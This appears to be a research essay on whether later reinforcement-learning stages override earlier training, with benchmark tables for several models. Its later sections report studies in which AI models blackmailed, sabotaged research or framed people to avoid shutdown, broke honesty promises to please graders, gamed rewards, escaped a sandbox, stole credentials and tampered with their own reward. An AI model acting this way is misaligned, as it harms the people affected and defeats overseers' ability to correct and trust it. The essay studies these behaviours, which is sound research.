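If the product is 0.01, the last few hundred steps determine nearly everything along that direction, so a strong recency weight is justified. If it is 0.0001, stage two barely changes the result of stage one, and a recency weight would be misleading.

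Published settings are not enough to determine which row applies. At R1's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a product of 0.01 would require a curvature of about 3,300 and a product of 0.0001 a curvature of about 33, but DeepSeek does not report curvature. The stated learning rate may also be the wrong value for *a*, because some optimizers, such as the AdamW used by Wang and colleagues, rescale the update for each parameter.

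A large network also has many directions with different curvatures, so no single rate describes its forgetting. Suppose half of stage one's effect lies along a direction with a product of 0.01 and half along one with a product of 0.0001. After 400 steps, 49% of the total is left. After another 400, 46% is left, because the first half was already gone and the second half barely fades. A short later stage could therefore erase most of what a long one would.

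The curvature also depends on the prompts used in stage two. A direction that has no effect on stage two's rewards has zero curvature, so those rewards do not push the parameters back along it. Training on letter writing would therefore mainly erase changes that affect letters, and would harm mathematical skill only to the extent that that skill depends on the same directions. The quadratic model omits noisy updates, which can move parameters along flat directions and damage an earlier skill even when the rewards do not conflict.

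The pull of an unchanged reference policy weakens an earlier stage's contribution in a similar way. In an idealized algorithm that updates the log-odds of each answer directly, every step of stage two multiplies stage one's contribution by (1 − step size × b2). With a step size of 1 and b2 set to R1's penalty strength of 0.001, 67% of the contribution would remain after 400 steps, even with the original model kept as the reference policy. Over the same 400 steps, a reward difference of 1 in favor of the other answer would shift the log-odds by about 330. With a weak penalty, then, nearly all the overriding would come from a conflicting reward rather than from keeping the original reference policy.

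The quadratic model describes how the change from stage one fades, but stage two also adds its own changes. A trained model could retain 96% of stage one's effect and still behave in the opposite way because stage two moved it further in the other direction. A behavioral test would record this as an override, even though stage one would still be affecting the model's behavior.

### When recency matters

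A later stage should get extra weight when its grader ranks answers to similar prompts differently from the earlier grader, and the model still produces the answers that the later grader ranks higher. The case is stronger if the later stage is long, changes parameters that the earlier behavior depends on, or keeps the model close to a reference policy from before the earlier stage. If the prompts are separate, or the later grader neither rewards nor penalizes what the earlier one rewarded, being last is a weak reason to give a stage more weight. When the reference policy is updated regularly, a long early stage can outweigh a short late one.

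Because verifiers scored R1's answers to reasoning prompts until the end of training, there is little reason to expect that the last 400 steps overrode what the model had learned about getting correct answers. Traits that appear on both kinds of prompt, such as tone and length, are more likely to have been overridden, because they affected the reward models' scores but had little effect on the accuracy checks. A single recency weight for the whole model that was right for tone would therefore probably be too high for mathematical accuracy.

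## Capabilities before and after later stages

In theory, a later grader overrides an earlier one mainly when the two rank answers to similar prompts differently. Checking this on real models requires scores from before and after each stage, which few developers publish. Preference rewards came late in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and early in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade. All three models kept most of their skills from earlier stages. However, an academic experiment with a different sequence of stages showed that a model can lose nearly all of its gains in mathematics.

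### Preference rewards late in training

DeepSeek tested R1's intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model. In the table below, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a judge model to compare pairs of replies to open-ended requests. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. AIME 2024 contains 30 competition math problems, and the Codeforces rating estimates how the model would rank in programming contests.

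| Benchmark | First supervised stage | First reinforcement learning stage | Second supervised stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

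The second supervised stage restarted from the base model, so the middle two columns come from separately trained models, and the difference between them does not measure forgetting. The other two differences each show how a single set of weights changed.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that during the final stage, scores rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, but by only 1.7 on AIME, or about half a problem. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem, or 1,920 in all, so the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is at most 1.3 points. Scores fell on only three of the paper's 20 benchmarks, by 0.2 points on each of two tests of general knowledge and by 3.2 on a set of Chinese factual questions.

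These gains cannot be attributed to the preference rewards alone, because the reward models were used only for the last 400 steps and DeepSeek published no checkpoint from just before that point. The first reinforcement learning stage gives a rough idea of what verifiers do by themselves. It raised AlpacaEval by 5.7 points and lowered ArenaHard by 3.8, so the reward models probably produced most of the later gain, although the first stage began from a different checkpoint. Some scores could also have fallen during the last 400 steps. The table would look the same if AIME had reached 83 before the reward models were added and then dropped to 79.8.

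ArenaHard is also unusually close to the training reward. DeepSeek-V3 labeled the pairs for the helpfulness reward model using ArenaHard's prompt format, and the benchmark uses another language model as its judge. Some of the 16.7 points could come from learning to produce answers that such judges score highly.

When DeepSeek trained with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and attributes it to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. But a lower Codeforces score does not show that the replies earning those rewards had become worse. The model could also have forgotten some of its programming skill, especially if the run included few programming prompts, and DeepSeek does not describe the mix. A better reward model would help with reward hacking, but if the cause was forgetting, more programming prompts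 would help. Whatever the cause, the released R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points during the final stage.

Qwen3-32B gives a cleaner comparison because each stage continued from the previous stage's weights. These are its scores when it reasons at length before answering:

| Benchmark | Reasoning stage | Supervised fusion | General stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
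| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Tool use (in-house test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

Supervised fusion, the stage that taught the model to answer with or without long reasoning, accounts for 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME and 1.2 of the 2.7 lost on LiveCodeBench. General reinforcement learning accounts for the remaining 0.5 and 1.5 points. The 0.5-point change on AIME is well within sampling noise, and the 1.9-point change is little more than half a problem. If the later stages did reduce mathematical ability, most of the loss probably came before the preference reward model was in use. Programming scores continued to fall after it was introduced.

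The Qwen Team conjectures in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized abilities, and accepts this loss in exchange for versatility. Combining two ways of answering in one model may also have hurt performance. Wang and colleagues, who trained Nemotron-Cascade, note that the Qwen Team later returned to separate models and that the dedicated reasoning models did much better, though these later models may have improved for other reasons. When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model both ways, the combined version scored 59.2 on LiveCodeBench after supervised training and the dedicated one scored 59.6.

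The largest Qwen3 model shows no such loss in mathematics. It scored 85.1 on AIME 2024 after the reasoning stage and 85.7 after the final stage, though the Qwen Team may have measured the two scores differently. Larger models may be better able to learn new skills without losing old ones, but two models are too few to establish this.

### Preference rewards early in training

Nemotron-Cascade tests the reverse order. After supervised training, NVIDIA used a reward model to train for human preferences, then went on to instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. These are the scores of its combined 8-billion-parameter model after each stage:

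| Benchmark | Supervised | Preferences | Instructions | Mathematics | Code | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

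Preference training raised the model's ArenaHard score 20.1 points above its supervised starting point, and the model kept 17.9 points (89%) of that gain by the end of training. Dedicated reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters kept about 78% of their gains. All three models lost the most during instruction following, the stage most similar to preference training.

A strong recency weight would be badly wrong for instruction following, because the combined model kept 90% of its ArenaHard gain through about 3,000 steps of later training. Under the quadratic model of forgetting, that corresponds to losing about 0.004% per step, so a 400-step stage would remove only 1.5% of the gain.

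On IFEval, by contrast, preference training lowered the score from 70.8 to 50.1, undoing part of the gain from supervised training, and the next stage raised it to 90.4. Wang and colleagues explain that the preference prompts resembled those in IFEval, and that the reward model favored qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. For example, a lively 350-word summary may score well with a reward model even though the user set a limit of 300. A verifier has the opposite weakness and gives full marks to a bad 250-word summary. Theory predicts an override in this kind of conflict, and here a verifier overrode the effects of a reward model.

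Wang and colleagues had to protect the earlier preference training from that verifier. In early experiments, using the verifier alone lowered scores for human preference. For the combined model, they limited instruction training to replies without long reasoning. For the dedicated reasoning models, they combined the two graders:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the reply follows every instruction, and 0 otherwise

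Here z is the reward model's score, normalized within the group of rollouts. A reply that follows the instructions always gets a higher reward than one that does not, and the reward model ranks the replies that do. The 78% retention in the dedicated models is therefore partly due to continued preference training. A later stage that used only the verifier would probably have preserved less.

Preference training also improved skills that its prompts didn't cover. It raised the LiveCodeBench score by 11.0 points without any mathematics or programming prompts, more than twice the 4.7 points gained in the code stage. Crediting the code verifiers alone for the model's programming ability would therefore miss most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from preference training to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which leaves more of the length limit for solving the problem.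 Leaving mathematics prompts in the preference stage, however, lowered the AIME 2025 score by about 2%.

Nemotron-Cascade ended with a software engineering stage, in which a proposed patch earned full reward if it matched the human patch exactly. If it differed but was a valid change to the code, a judge model estimated the probability that the two patches were equivalent. Counting only this stage could therefore make the recipe look mostly model-graded, although the preference stage came first.

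### Why NVIDIA changed the order

Wang and colleagues tried other stage orders for the first model. They originally trained on mathematics and code before preferences and instructions, but found that mathematics training worked better and needed fewer steps when it started from a model already trained on preferences. Swapping only the preference and instruction stages gave much worse results.

For the next model, NVIDIA nevertheless put instruction following first. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train first on instructions, then on a mixture of science questions and tool use, followed by distillation, preferences, long documents, code, and software engineering. They argue that no order is best for every model, because how much the stages interfere with each other depends on how the model already behaves. Better supervised data and more complex tasks had changed that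 behavior.

They ran instruction training first mainly because it still harmed preference scores, while the new preference training had a negligible effect on instruction following. With this order, later training could repair the damage. It also let them train instruction following with only a verifier and no reward model, and it produced an early checkpoint that could later serve as a teacher.

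The preference stage had itself changed in several ways:

| Feature of preference training | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Reward model that returns a score | Reward model that writes out a comparison |
| Steps | About 800 | About 30 |
| Rollouts | About 819,000 | About 61,000 |
| Penalty for drift | None | 0.03 |

Wang and colleagues had suggested that a stronger reward model that could account for strict instructions would reduce the conflict. The later result fits this, but using a thirteenth as many rollouts and adding a penalty could also have protected instruction following. Yang and colleagues also found that when they ran preference training both with and without long reasoning, as NVIDIA had done for the first combined model, instruction following fell too far to recover fully, so they trained only with long reasoning. Preference training came later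 in the second recipe but did less damage, so the strength and design of a stage can matter more than its position.

### Severe forgetting

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to work as an agent, a model that completes tasks by using tools. The stages covered, in order, mathematics, question answering with a search tool, customer service for an online shop, and instruction following. The mathematics and instruction stages used only reinforcement learning. The search and e-commerce stages began with supervised training, which taught the model the format for calling tools.

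| Benchmark | Base model | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 6.46 | 25.83 | 23.33 | 6.04 | 10.21 |
| Natural Questions, for search | 13.3 | 22.0 | 45.2 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| τ³-Retail, for e-commerce | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| IFEval | 46.0 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 84.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 65.1 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 67.3 | 79.5 |

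Each AIME score averages 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, so the model gave 124 correct answers out of 480 after the mathematics stage. Search training reduced the total to 112. The model gave 29 correct answers after the e-commerce stage, two fewer than the base model, and the instruction stage raised the total to 49.

That partial recovery suggests the model had not lost all of the underlying ability. The last stage did not target search or general knowledge, yet the model's Natural Questions score rose by 18.9 points and its MMLU-Redux score returned to slightly above its earlier peak. E-commerce training had probably changed how the model used its knowledge, since learning to follow instructions is unlikely to have retaught it so many facts.

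A test of individual tokens also suggests that the damage was selective. The researchers took text generated by the mathematics checkpoint and checked whether each later checkpoint ranked the same next token first. At most positions the mathematics checkpoint had been confident, and there the later checkpoints nearly always ranked the same token first. Most of the changes came at the few positions where it had been uncertain. The test keeps the preceding text fixed, so it does not show how one different token early in a solution can lead to a completely different answer.

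Earlier stages can also make later learning less effective, although the evidence is weaker. In *ACLArena*, a model trained for search directly from the base model scored 49.9 on Natural Questions, while the model that had first trained on mathematics scored 45.2. A separate instruction model scored 86.2 on IFEval, compared with 84.8 for the sequential model. But the sequential model did about as well as the separate one on e-commerce and on harder search questions. These results all come from one base model and one order of stages.

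### Why the results differ

Retention can be estimated from scores as:

(final score − score before the stage) / (score after the stage − score before it)

| Pipeline and earlier stage | Benchmark | Gain in that stage | Gain left at the end | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade, preferences | ArenaHard | 20.1 | 17.9 | 89% |
| Nemotron-Cascade, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 73% |
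| Nemotron-Cascade, code | LiveCodeBench v5 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 79% |
| ACLArena, mathematics | AIME 2026 | 19.4 | 3.8 | 19% |
| ACLArena, search | Natural Questions | 23.2 | 11.5 | 50% |
| ACLArena, e-commerce | τ³-Retail | 32.0 | 27.6 | 86% |

These are estimates of the net effect, because later stages can raise a score as well as lower it. Percentages based on small gains are also unreliable. For example, the 1.8 points that Nemotron-Cascade lost on AIME 2025 are about half a problem.

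Both models in the table started from Qwen3-8B-Base, so model size can't explain the gap between the two pipelines. But the models differed greatly by the time reinforcement learning began. NVIDIA had already given its model extensive supervised training in mathematics, code, tool use and software engineering, and it scored 83.6 on AIME 2024 before any reinforcement learning. The ACLArena model first learned to use tools in the middle of the sequence. Refining skills a model already has may disturb its other skills less than introducing new ones, but neither experiment tested this.

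The supervised steps inside ACLArena's stages probably contributed to the collapse. Supervised training typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. Nemotron-Cascade had no supervised steps once reinforcement learning began, and most of Qwen3-32B's loss on AIME followed a supervised stage. But ACLArena's search stage also included supervised training and did little harm to mathematics. The scores at the end of the e-commerce stage reflect both supervised training and reinforcement learning, so they do not show which caused the collapse.

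Overlap between tasks explains the fall in IFEval scores in Nemotron-Cascade much better than it explains the loss in mathematics in ACLArena. Customer service and competition mathematics share almost no prompts, and the e-commerce reward did not penalize correct mathematics, so the loss must have come through shared parameters. ACLArena found that training on different tasks moved the weights in different directions, and treats this as a cause of forgetting. But different directions are not enough to cause forgetting, because two perpendicular changes can be added without canceling each other.

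Answer format is another possible explanation, and it fits the partial recovery well. The e-commerce stage involved conversations with simulated customers and up to 15 tools. A model that has learned to take short turns or call a tool may do badly on a test that requires a long solution and a final number, even if it can still do the mathematics. The separate instruction model may show the same effect, since it got all 480 of its AIME 2026 attempts wrong while its MMLU-Redux score rose from 65.1 to 80.2. This is still conjecture, but researchers could test it by reading the failed answers, or by adding a few worked solutions to the prompt and seeing whether the score recovers without further training.

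### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The scores from Nemotron-Cascade's later stages support Wang and colleagues' argument that on-policy reinforcement learning preserves old behaviors that still earn rewards. The mathematics, code and software engineering stages each changed the combined model's ArenaHard score by one point or less. The smaller weight changes in ACLArena are also consistent with the argument.

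There are clear exceptions. The 20.7-point fall in IFEval happened in a stage that used on-policy reinforcement learning and no supervised training. The ACLArena instruction model also used only reinforcement learning, yet it lost all of the base model's limited success on AIME. A small change to the weights can evidently have a large effect on behavior. On-policy training seems to harm unrelated skills less, but it does not prevent losses in a skill that conflicts with the reward.

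A model can forget how to solve problems even in the subject it is being trained on. During mathematics training, NVIDIA removed problems that the model always solved, but returned each one to the training set with a probability of 1% to guard against such forgetting.

None of these experiments compares supervised training and reinforcement learning on the same new task while matching final performance on it. Without that control, a method may appear to cause less forgetting simply because the model learned less of the new task.

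### Recovering earlier skills

Developers can restore a lost skill by using an earlier checkpoint as a teacher or training again on examples of the skill. Yang and colleagues used three teachers partway through training Nemotron-Cascade 2: one for mathematics, one for human preferences, and one for instructions, science and tool use. They found that the best mathematics teacher was the original supervised checkpoint, from before any reinforcement learning, because some verifier-graded training shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its mathematics.

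In 52 steps, distillation raised the model's score on the difficult prompts in a newer version of ArenaHard from 71.5 to 85.5, and its creative writing score from 40.6 to 71.0. Preference training from the same checkpoint took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2 on the same tests. This comparison leaves out the training of the preference teacher, so it shows only that distillation is an efficient way to transfer a skill that another checkpoint already has. For Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model, distillation reached 74.4 on AIME 2024 using 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 using 17,920.

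The ACLArena researchers compared several remedies on the same tasks:

| Method | AIME 2026 | Natural Questions | τ³-Retail | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training only | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Distillation from the four stage checkpoints | 21.25 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Supervised replay | 22.29 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Averaging the four checkpoints' weights | 14.79 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
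| Separate adapters for each task | 21.04 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Distillation recovered about 70% of the AIME points lost since the mathematics stage and had little effect on the newer skills. Supervised replay used accepted outputs from four models, each trained on one task. It recovered slightly more mathematics and search performance than distillation, but the IFEval score fell by 31.2 points even though the replayed data included examples of following instructions. Replay therefore does not guarantee retention. Qwen3-32B also had small losses during supervised fusion, even though it was trained on its own earlier reasoning.

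The last method started with supervised replay from all four tasks, froze the shared weights, and then used reinforcement learning to train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each task. The system chooses an adapter based on the tools and instructions in the current environment, so training one adapter cannot overwrite another. The researchers did not test ambiguous environments or tasks that require several adapters at once.

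In the distilled ACLArena model, the mathematics verifiers last scored outputs three stages before the end of the original sequence, but the checkpoint they helped produce then supervised a quarter of the prompts in the final round of training. Weighting graders by how recently they were used would miss that influence.

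## Whether later training removes dispositions learned earlier

A benchmark score shows how a model behaves on the benchmark's prompts, which is not enough to tell whether a later grader changed what the model tends to pursue. Suppose a coding model honestly reports that a test failed. It may do this because the user needs to know, or because it expects a grader to penalize false reports. Either way it would get full marks on an honesty benchmark, but a model with the second motive would act differently on a task where a false report seemed likely to earn more reward. The same honest behavior can therefore come from different dispositions, where a disposition is whatever determines how the model acts across many situations, including ones that appeared in neither training nor testing.

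A later stage can therefore reverse a behavior without removing the underlying disposition. In a coverage-limited override, for example, the later training determines behavior on prompts like its own but has little effect on others. The late grader would then get nearly all the weight on prompts like those in its training and very little elsewhere.

### Safety training that covered only chat

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did so. Nearly all of those models' safety training was chat without tools, while the blackmail test has the model call tools on its own.

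They consider three explanations. The safety training might have encouraged the behavior by accident, the capability training might have generalized badly, or the safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. They favor the third. On a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. They also point out that misbehavior kept falling during further reinforcement learning, but that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence against the capability training explanation.

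Kutasov and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training Sonnet 4 on more examples. The rates below are averages over three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
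| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

A judge model had filtered the responses in the second and third rows, keeping only those in which the model avoided the bad action. The two sets would look nearly equivalent by a count of accepted examples, but training on one removed 7 of the 22 points and training on the other removed 19. The difference came from the text around the action, which the judge's criterion did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting responses with the preference model they used for ordinary chat training, which worked even less well than the judge. They believe the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in these scenarios. Extending a late grader to new prompts may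 therefore achieve little if the grader is reliable only on the old ones.

Even the successful training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence than this comparison.

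Coverage includes a prompt's format as well as its subject. In another experiment, the researchers added varied system prompts and descriptions of irrelevant tools to chat environments built around harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. Scores on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios then improved faster during training, a small but statistically significant effect. Grader shares would not change with these additions if the same graders scored the same number of rollouts.

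How much of a behavior later training appears to remove also depends on the test. Suppose safety training cuts a bad behavior from 20% to 1% in chat but leaves it at 20% in agentic tasks. An evaluation with 90% chat prompts and 10% agentic prompts would give a rate of 2.9%, an apparent reduction of 86%. With equal numbers of each, the rate would be 10.5%, an apparent reduction of about half. A stage weight based on either figure would be wrong for both chat and agentic tasks.

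### Opposed beliefs about the grader

A model that aims to please graders could pass every test it recognizes as one, no matter how many prompts are used. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their graders and observed whether the models' behavior changed to match. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

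The method has three steps.

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader may prefer double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model under study on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
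3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each follows the grader's supposed preference.

The documents describe what each authority wants but not how AI models respond, because a model could simply imitate a described response. Putting the preferences in documents instead of the prompt makes the model less likely to suspect a test. When the researchers showed models conflicts between such preferences directly, some sided with the user and said they did so because graders would reward it.

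The beliefs have to be opposed because a model may infer what one authority wants from what another wants. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks might use them because it assumes that users like them too. If it also learns that users want the opposite, that assumption can't explain why it uses them.

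For a feature f, such as double quotation marks, the researchers measure:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, user opposes it) − logit R(user prefers f, grader opposes it)

R is the rate at which the model uses the feature, and logit R is ln[R / (1 − R)]. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each of which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

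They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average preference for the grader over other authorities rose during the run, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than others. Preferences between pairs of authorities that excluded the grader changed comparatively little, so the run did not simply make the model more responsive to whatever it had read.

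In another test, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, then found that it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
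|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. But when the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint did under either belief. Someone who tested both checkpoints only with that belief would conclude that reinforcement learning had made o3 more honest.

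As a side effect, both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

This result gives a possible mechanism for coverage-limited override. Højmark and colleagues argue that if developers train a reward-seeking model against some bad behavior, the model may learn only that graders penalize the behavior in that setting. Its scores there would improve, but it would still tend to follow the grader and could return to the old behavior wherever it expected a different reward. They cite earlier research in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The o3 experiment does not test the argument directly, because the checkpoints had no later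 safety stage that might have removed the tendency.

The tendency also does not always grow. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. This was a small course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways to identify why the results differed. Still, the result shows that a high verifier share is not proof of reward-seeking.

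### Cheating that appears only in graded tasks

The behavior that graders reward in practice may matter more than how many rollouts they score. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b trained with rewards for cheating. Changing the beliefs of the unmodified model shifted its behavior towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the cheating models. Two developers could use verifiers for the same share of rollouts and produce models with different dispositions because one developer had better tests.

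Anthropic examined this on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an Opus-class model with extensive reinforcement learning in 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never made such attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

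In tests with no clear grader, and no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the same model appeared aligned. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the experiment, reports that the model refused to help a user plan a terrorist attack and refused to escape onto the internet, but that the researchers could change this behavior by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. Here the later training dominated the model's behavior in graded tasks but had little visible effect on ordinary conversation. An auditor who used only conversations would have given this last stage a weight near zero.

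The experiment has no safety stage after the cheating, so it does not show whether preference training would have removed the tendency or only hidden it in chat. It also gives no reason to infer from the mix of graders that a model is scheming, meaning that it hides long-term aims of its own. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. The measure used by Højmark and colleagues does not distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, and a grader share contains even less information about motives.

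Bad behavior sometimes spreads beyond graded tasks. The essay contrasts this model with one that Owain Evans and coauthors had earlier trained to write insecure code, which also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Hitler. These wider effects did not appear when the prompt explained that the code was for a cybersecurity class. The model's apparent understanding of why it was writing the code affected what it learned from writing it. Developers use the same idea in inoculation prompting, where the training prompt permits a form of cheating so that the model is less likely to take it as permission to misbehave in general. Højmark and colleagues describe this as only a partial remedy.

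The essay also reports two conjectures about which habits spread. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suggests that reflexes, such as a sensational writing style, carry over from graded training to ordinary use, but plans that a model works out over many steps do not. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, reportedly puts more weight on the grader. In his view, a model can cheat an automated check outright but can only nudge a rubric-based score upward, through flattery or small adjustments, and it treats people more like rubric graders. If either is right, reward models used late in training could affect a model's tone almost everywhere, while verifiers mainly affect how it pursues a measurable goal. Both are informal judgments, and neither comes from an experiment that varied the graders.

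### Varied training and general strategies

*Physics of RL*, a post that analyzes a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to learn reward-seeking instead of a separate method for each task. A method that works in one environment gets practice only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be useful in every environment.

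A simple calculation shows how training in many environments can favor a general strategy of pleasing the grader over methods specific to each environment. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of whatever strategy it rewards by 1.01. After 1,000 steps in one environment, the odds of both the general strategy and that environment's specific method would have grown by a factor of about 21,000. If the general strategy started out 10,000 times less likely, it would still be 10,000 times less likely. If the same 1,000 steps were split evenly among 100 environments, each specific method would get 10 steps and grow by a factor of only 1.1, while the general strategy would still grow by 21,000, enough to overtake every specific method. This assumes that practice in one environment carries over completely to the others, which happens only partly in real models.

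In the toy model, even a very unlikely strategy can win if training is diverse enough. The number of environments would then matter as well as the number of rollouts. A verifier share of 90% could mean a million rollouts of competition mathematics or a million rollouts spread over dozens of kinds of task, and the second would favor general strategies more. Such strategies can be good, such as a habit of checking one's work, which is useful in many environments.

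The results for o3 and for the model trained in 80 environments fit the hypothesis, but neither study varied the number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Measuring those pressures at each stage would be a much more direct test of whether dispositions persist than counting graders.

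### Alignment training that carries over

Despite the evidence for narrow effects, a modest amount of training has sometimes had wide ones. The clearest example is the advice data in *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the model had no tools and faced no threat itself. Training on this data worked as well in the agentic scenarios as training on the far larger set of near copies of the test, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit.

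The result depended on the quality of the reasoning in the training data. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Chat training can therefore affect behavior outside chat, so the missing tools only partly explain Claude 4's behavior.

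Training on documents also had a wide effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on text about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, none written to resemble the tests, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. To see whether such gains last, they trained three versions of a smaller model on the constitution documents, left a fourth without them, and then gave all four the same kind of reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their advantage to the end.

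This is evidence of retention, but from an easy case, because the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness and so rewarded much the same behavior as the documents encouraged. Long training on coding tasks that a model can cheat on would be a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5 and saw improvements, but it changed other data, environments and rewards at the same time.

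OpenAI found something similar with rewards alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the company mixed a small share of conversations testing traits such as honesty and concern for people's well-being into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking. When the researchers later fine-tuned the model on harmful material, the good traits eroded less than in the comparison model. A grader with a small share of the rollouts can have a large and lasting effect, at least when it rewards something that applies to many situations.

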